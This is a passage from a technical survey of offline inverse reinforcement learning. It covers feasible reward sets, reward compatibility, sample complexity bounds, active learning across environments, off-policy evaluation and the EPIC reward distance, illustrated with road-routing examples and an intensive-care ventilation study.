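The benchmarks also make cloning look better than it would on many real tasks. The simulated robots move almost deterministically and start from similar positions, so a policy that accurately copies one complete trajectory can follow it with little drift. When Li and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of ten trajectories, ValueDICE failed even with access to the simulator, while discriminator-actor-critic still worked.

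*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, using the log of the cloned policy as the reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as using the normalized reward. Comparing policies under those conditions therefore doesn't require a more elaborate reward.

### What other data and changed conditions add

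The objection is much weaker when the log also contains imperfect behaviour. Cloning can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, and on medium-replay data it scored 20.9, compared with 50.0 for TROFI with 5% of trajectories ranked. If the expert's data are labelled, cloning can train on them alone, but it then learns nothing from the other transitions about recovering from mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' method used those transitions and beat cloning in eight of nine settings. Their cloning baseline may have been weak, though. It reached only 37% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah, with large differences between runs, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that regularization could have helped.

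Another reply is that a reward remains useful when conditions change, such as when route A's toll rises. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward with medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay data, and trained a new policy there. That policy performed about as well as one trained by running their whole IRL method on the medium-replay data. The reward can therefore be reused with another log, but the experiment doesn't test the harder transfer to a different robot or different dynamics. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn coped with changes in the environment, including unseen goals.

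When the dynamics change, the choice among rewards that explain the expert's behavior equally well also starts to matter. Using the log of the cloned policy as the reward may then give wrong answers, and so may IQ-Learn's preference for small rewards. GenPQR can recover the right reward, but only if its normalization assumption holds and the expert fits the maximum entropy model.

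## 2021 to 2026: what logged data can prove, and testing a reward without running it

An offline algorithm usually returns a single reward, chosen by a rule such as high likelihood or small size. Since 2021, theorists have studied the full set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour and how far a log can narrow that set. This depends mostly on the actions that nobody in the log took. They have also developed a way to test a proposed reward against a log without running a policy.

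### The feasible reward set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues introduced the feasible reward set in 2021. It contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^*(r) = J^E(r) \,\}.$$

Here $J^E(r)$ is the average total that the expert's policy earns under the reward $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the most that any policy could earn. The set always includes the zero reward. Estimating the whole set postpones choosing a single reward, so any error in the estimate comes from the data, not from the rule for choosing.

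Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a result of Ng and Russell that describes the set explicitly. Take a task with $H$ steps. Choose any number $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, and any penalty $A_h(s,a) \ge 0$. The reward

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s]$$

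is then feasible. If the expert is optimal from every state, every feasible reward has this form. Along the expert's trajectories the $V$ terms cancel in pairs, so $V_h(s)$ is what the expert earns from state $s$ onwards, and any other action earns less by $A_h(s,a)$. The difference between the $V$ terms is a shaping term like the one in adversarial IRL.

The expectation is over the states that action $a$ leads to, so the learner has to know where an action leads to calculate its reward, even if the expert never takes that action.

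### A turn that nobody took

Suppose a driver at a fork always turns left, onto a paved road. No logged driver has ever turned right, so the right turn might lead to a gravel road, another paved road or a motorway. Someone proposes a reward of 0 for gravel, 1 for a paved road and 2 for a motorway. If the right turn leads to gravel or another paved road, the driver is choosing well under this reward. If it leads to a motorway, the driver gives up one unit on every trip and the reward is not feasible. More logged left turns would not show where the right turn leads, so they could not determine whether the reward is feasible.

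Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use a similar two-action problem to prove that some rewards are impossible to assess reliably even with an infinite log. A year earlier, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, had shown what a log can still establish. They define an inner set of rewards that are feasible wherever the unlogged actions lead, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible for at least one possibility. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no method can narrow the gap from the same kind of data. For the fork, three proposals give three different verdicts:

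| Proposed reward | Left turn | Right turn, lowest | Right turn, highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel 0, paved 1, motorway 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Undecided |
| Gravel 0, paved 2, motorway 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Feasible |
| Gravel 0, paved 1, motorway 2, plus 3 for turning right | 1 | 3 | 5 | Not feasible |

A log from the expert alone is especially weak evidence. If we add a toll of 1 on the left turn to the reward that prefers paved roads, the left turn is worth 1 and the right turn could be worth 2, so a feasible reward becomes undecided. Lazzati and colleagues call the general result a bitter lesson. When the data come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the inner set gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. The log therefore can't confirm any reward under which the expert accepts less reward now for more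 later. Explaining such choices is one of the main reasons to infer a reward instead of cloning the expert.

One logged right turn by someone else would help a lot. If it shows that the road always leads to gravel, the right turn is worth 0 and the left turn is worth 1 after the toll, so the reward with the toll is feasible.

### Measuring how badly a reward fits

Another weakness of the feasible set is that one unusual choice can change it drastically. One example is a one-step problem with $S$ equally likely states and two actions, where the reward is a single weight $\theta$ for the first action and zero for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible. An algorithm needs the expert's action in all $S$ states to distinguish these cases, even though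 the reward has only one unknown number. On the Google Maps road graph, that would mean at least 200 million observations.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proposed reward compatibility as a way round this, and the 2025 paper extended it to fixed datasets and imperfect experts. It replaces the yes-or-no question with the expert's shortfall:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^E(r).$$

With 1,000 states and $\theta = 1$, a single exception adds only 0.001 to the expert's average shortfall, so the reward still fits very well. In another example from the 2025 paper, an expert eats a muffin. The feasible set excludes a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for cake, which leaves a shortfall of 0.01, just as it excludes a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for cake, which leaves a shortfall of 1.

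A low shortfall is only weak evidence for a reward, though. The zero reward has no shortfall, while the maximum entropy reward for the driver's ten trips has a shortfall of 0.45 because three of the trips took worse routes. Halving every reward also halves the shortfall, so a user has to fix the scale of the reward before comparing candidates. If the expert is known to be imperfect, Lazzati and colleagues instead ask whether the shortfall lies within a stated range, which can exclude the zero reward.

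Their offline algorithm tests a proposed reward in four steps:

1. Average the reward's total over the expert's trajectories, which estimates $J^E(r)$.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities of every action that appears in the log, separately for each state and time step.
3. Plan backwards from the last step twice. In one pass, every unlogged action leads to the best possible next state. In the other, it leads to the worst.
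4. Subtract the result of step 1 from both planning results.

This gives a range for the shortfall, which is 0 to 1 for the proposal that prefers motorways to paved roads. A user who tolerates a shortfall of 0.2 could neither accept nor reject that reward, but would know that a missing action is the reason. The planning takes on the order of $HS^2A$ operations for $A$ actions, or about 400 million for 40 steps, 1,000 states and ten actions. The method works only when the states form a finite list that the log covers reasonably well, so it can't be applied directly to camera images.

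The 2024 algorithm PIRLO also allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities of logged actions. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it as a sanity check on other IRL algorithms' output, and they ran it on highway driving data with human-interpretable rewards. PIRLO assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic and that the log includes the expert's action in every state the expert visits.

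### How much data the guarantees need

With known dynamics, a planner can calculate $J^*(r)$ exactly, so only $J^E(r)$ needs data. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the analysis in *Reward Compatibility* gives

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

as a sufficient number of demonstrations to test $n$ rewards, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $\epsilon$ is the total error. Half of that error is set aside for estimating $J^*$. For one reward, 40 steps, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, this comes to about 880. The number of states doesn't matter.

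It does matter once the learner has to estimate the dynamics. An early result, Komanduru and Honorio's *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), derived a lower bound of order $n \log n$ when the transition probabilities come from observed trajectories, where $n$ is the number of states. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can request a sample for any state and action. They found that estimating the feasible set takes on the order of

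$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

samples. Requesting the same number for every state and action is enough, and apart from logarithmic factors no method can do better in the worst case.

Zhao and colleagues gave guarantees for learners without such a simulator. Their offline algorithm puts estimated transition probabilities into the formula for feasible rewards. Like other pessimistic methods, it subtracts a penalty for rarely logged actions. The penalty keeps each estimated reward from exceeding the true reward with the same $V$ and $A$.

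The amount of data needed depends on a coverage number $C^*$, which measures how much more often the policy under evaluation visits each state and action than the log does. About $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to estimate all the feasible rewards, and Zhao and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about $H^2SC^*\min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$. The upper bound's dependence on states and coverage is therefore close to the best possible if there are at least as many actions as states, which is rare in practice. The upper bound resembles those for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, apart from a factor of at most about $S$, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is in this sense no harder.

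This conclusion has two limits. First, the data must contain the expert's action in each logged state, or at least a label saying whether the logged action is one the expert would take. A log from other drivers has neither, so someone would have to ask the expert. Second, the error is an average over the states visited by a policy that the log covers. If that policy is the expert's own, the guarantee implies that a planner using the estimated reward can do nearly as well as the expert, but it does not establish the value of turning right at the fork.

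The table gives the leading terms of the main bounds, without constants, logarithms or the confidence level. $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the behaviour policy produces.

| Access to the dynamics | Result | What the method estimates | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state and action on request | Metelli and colleagues | The feasible set | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
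| New trajectories | Zhao and colleagues | The feasible rewards, compared under every policy | $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| New trajectories | Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | The shortfall of any reward | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| New trajectories, dynamics linear in $d$ features | Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | The shortfall of any linear reward | $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Fixed log | Zhao and colleagues | The feasible rewards, compared under one covered policy | $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ |
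| Fixed log | Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | The range of possible shortfalls for any reward | $H^4S/(\epsilon^2 d_{\min})$ |

The rows measure error in different ways, so a smaller formula doesn't necessarily mean a better method. The biggest difference between online and offline learning is what $\epsilon$ measures. For an online learner, it is the error in the estimate of the true shortfall, which can be made as small as desired. In the last row, it is the error in the estimated ends of a range. More data reduces that error but doesn't narrow the true range, because its width depends on the missing actions.

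Rare events make the offline bound very large. If the rarest combination occurs in one trajectory out of 10,000, the bound contains a factor of 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing that combination at least once. The linear case has no offline row because the definition of the range depends on which individual states and actions the log covers, and in a large or continuous state space, most states and actions will never appear in the log.

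Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, estimate a feasible set from the expert's log alone. They describe it with linear constraints, so standard software can search it and a user can add further constraints, such as people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better. With $N$ trajectories, the expert's policy is optimal under any reward in their set to within an error of about

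$$B\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}},$$

plus a slack that the user chooses and a term that shrinks as the trajectories get longer. $B$ limits how many times more often than the expert a competing policy may visit any state and action.

The proof expresses each competing policy's visits as multiples of the expert's. This works only for policies that keep to actions the expert sometimes takes, because no multiple of zero is positive. The method also assigns a reward of zero to every unlogged action. At the fork, a reward of −1 for turning left can therefore pass the test, even though it makes the unlogged right turn look better. The guarantee is useful when the expert's behaviour varies, but the bitter lesson still applies.

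Because the zero reward also passes, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in their set that puts the expert furthest ahead of a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This requires a few trajectories from the poor policy. They tested the method on random problems with ten states and two actions, where the true rewards were 1.0 and 0.9. Their rewards generally produced policies closer to the true optimum than the likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues did, and adding comparisons between trajectories improved the results further. These problems were very small, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would perform on robots or road networks.

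### Watching the expert under different dynamics

Better coverage shows where each action leads, but some rewards would still be indistinguishable. Adding a shaping term to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so even a complete log of an expert who follows the maximum entropy model exactly can't reveal whether the term is there. In the earlier bridge example, the original and shifted rewards disagreed only about an extended toll road, so a few trips after the city built the extension would show which was wrong.

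A change to the reward goes undetected in two environments only if it acts as a shaping term in both. A shaping term depends on where actions lead, so almost no change meets this condition when the two environments' dynamics differ enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite several results showing that two environments can be enough. They study which environments to choose when each demonstration is expensive. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

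Their method assumes a linear reward and calculates how much information each environment gives about each direction in the space of weights. A direction has no information if changing the weights along it wouldn't alter the expert's behaviour there. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Ask for demonstrations in every available environment in turn, until the estimated weights are reliable enough to guide the choice.
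2. Calculate how much each environment would add relative to the information already collected, and ask for the next demonstrations where this gain is largest. Then re-estimate the weights and repeat.

Suppose a city offers two road layouts. A demonstration in the first gives 9 units of information about the driver's weight on time and none about tolls. A demonstration in the second gives 1 unit about time and 4 about tolls. After one demonstration in each, the totals are 10 for time and 4 for tolls. Another demonstration in the first layout would have a gain of 9/10, from time, and another in the second would have a gain of 4/4, from tolls, so the algorithm picks the second. The totals are then 11 and 8 and the gains are 9/11 and 4/8, so the algorithm goes back to the first.

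After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

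Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known level of randomness, although they extend the results to experts who deviate from it. The calculations use optimal values in each environment, which require a model of its dynamics. A user with a fixed log can't request new environments, but the log may already contain a natural change in environment, such as trips from before and after a bridge closed. The two sets of trips are worth keeping separate if the drivers' preferences stayed the same and they knew about the closure.

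### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A common check is to hold back some of the expert's trajectories and measure the probability the model assigns to the expert's actions in them. This detects overfitting and badly chosen features. It takes little extra work, although getting a policy from the reward may require a model of the dynamics.

Checking held-out likelihood can miss errors that would matter later. The maximum entropy reward for the ten trips gives new trips with the same mix of routes an average log probability of −0.80. Refitting the reward without tolls lowers this only to −0.82. But if the toll on route A rises to 3, the reward without tolls still predicts that 70% of trips will take A, while the full reward predicts 37%. The held-out scores are close because the logged tolls hardly varied.

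Shaping terms don't change the score. A cloned policy would also score −0.80 here by reproducing the shares of 70, 20 and 10%. A high likelihood therefore shows that the model predicts the expert well under familiar conditions, which cloning can often do without a reward. A stronger test is to hold back data from a different situation, such as a week with roadworks or another city, instead of a random sample of trips.

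### Overlap and off-policy evaluation

To estimate what would happen if someone followed the new policy, a user can begin by checking how often it chooses actions that the log contains in similar states. Small gaps add up over long tasks. If each step has a 95% chance of staying within the logged actions, only about 13% of 40-step trajectories stay within them throughout. The check is also incomplete because it covers only logged states, and the new policy may soon reach others.

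With good overlap, off-policy evaluation can estimate the new policy's results from the log. Measuring those results by the learned reward would be circular, because a policy trained on that reward will usually get a high estimate even if the reward is wrong. The estimate is informative if it uses a logged outcome that was not used to learn the reward.

Suppose the other drivers' log records whether each trip arrived on time. Those drivers chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

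| Route | Logged trips | On time | Weight per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

The weighted share of trips on time is (3.5×2 + 0.5×3 + 0.25×2)/(3.5×2 + 0.5×4 + 0.25×4) = 90%, compared with 70% in the log. If one of the two trips on A had been late, the estimate would have been 55%. A low effective sample size would be a sign that the estimate depends heavily on a few trips.

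An alternative is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to match the recorded outcome plus the estimated value of the new policy's next action. It avoids multiplying weights over many steps, but if the log doesn't contain that next action, the estimate of its value is a guess. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches and remain accurate in large samples if either the weights or the value function is right.

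None of these methods can detect a reason for acting that isn't recorded in the log. If the logged drivers took A only when the radio reported clear roads, A will look faster than it would be for a policy that takes it in all conditions. A larger log that also omits the radio reports would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

### Comparing two rewards directly

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor comparison, since doubling a reward or adding a shaping term changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and others introduced the EPIC distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to remove both effects. It first transforms each reward $R(s,a,s')$ into

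$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the program draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

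The calculation needs no policy, planner or transition probabilities, so it works offline. But it needs a second reward, and a user of IRL doesn't have the true one. The user can instead learn rewards from two halves of the log, or with two algorithms, and compare them. A large distance shows that the result depends on the sample or the method, but a small one may only mean that both runs share an arbitrary bias, such as one toward small rewards.

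EPIC also depends on which transitions are sampled. Two rewards may agree almost everywhere but differ on one flooded road, which hardly affects the correlation even though a planner could choose that road every day. Drawing the next state independently includes transitions that can't happen. EPIC therefore gives a positive distance between the two rewards in the earlier button example, although they produced the same behaviour until the buttons swapped destinations. This distance is useful if you expect the dynamics to change, but misleading otherwise.

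### A clinical example: taking patients off ventilators

Medicine suits offline IRL because hospitals have detailed records and can't let an algorithm experiment on patients. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care units*, tried to infer what clinicians were aiming for when they decided how much sedative to give and when to take a patient off a ventilator. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

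Yu and colleagues described treatment as a Markov decision process and used fitted Q-iteration, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, with boosted decision trees to learn policies from the records. They then used Bayesian IRL, which treats the reward weights as uncertain and updates them from the recorded decisions, to estimate how clinicians traded off several criteria. The inferred weights suggested that clinicians focused more on physiological stability, such as heart and breathing rates, than on oxygenation. To judge the result, they compared how closely the learned policy and policies trained on fixed rewards matched the clinicians' decisions.

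That is a form of the likelihood check and has the same blind spots. A close match shows that the weights help predict what these clinicians did, but not that the weights are the clinicians' real priorities, since other rewards could produce the same decisions. For example, if most patients already had acceptable oxygen levels by the time anyone considered removing the ventilator, oxygenation would vary little in the relevant records and could get a low weight even though every clinician checked it first.

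The records also can't show how a patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't receive, or what a clinician noticed at the bedside but didn't write down. The study assumes that the recorded decisions were close to optimal. If clinicians tended to keep patients sedated for too long, the inferred reward would treat prolonged sedation as a goal, and a policy trained on it would match the records more closely by repeating the habit.
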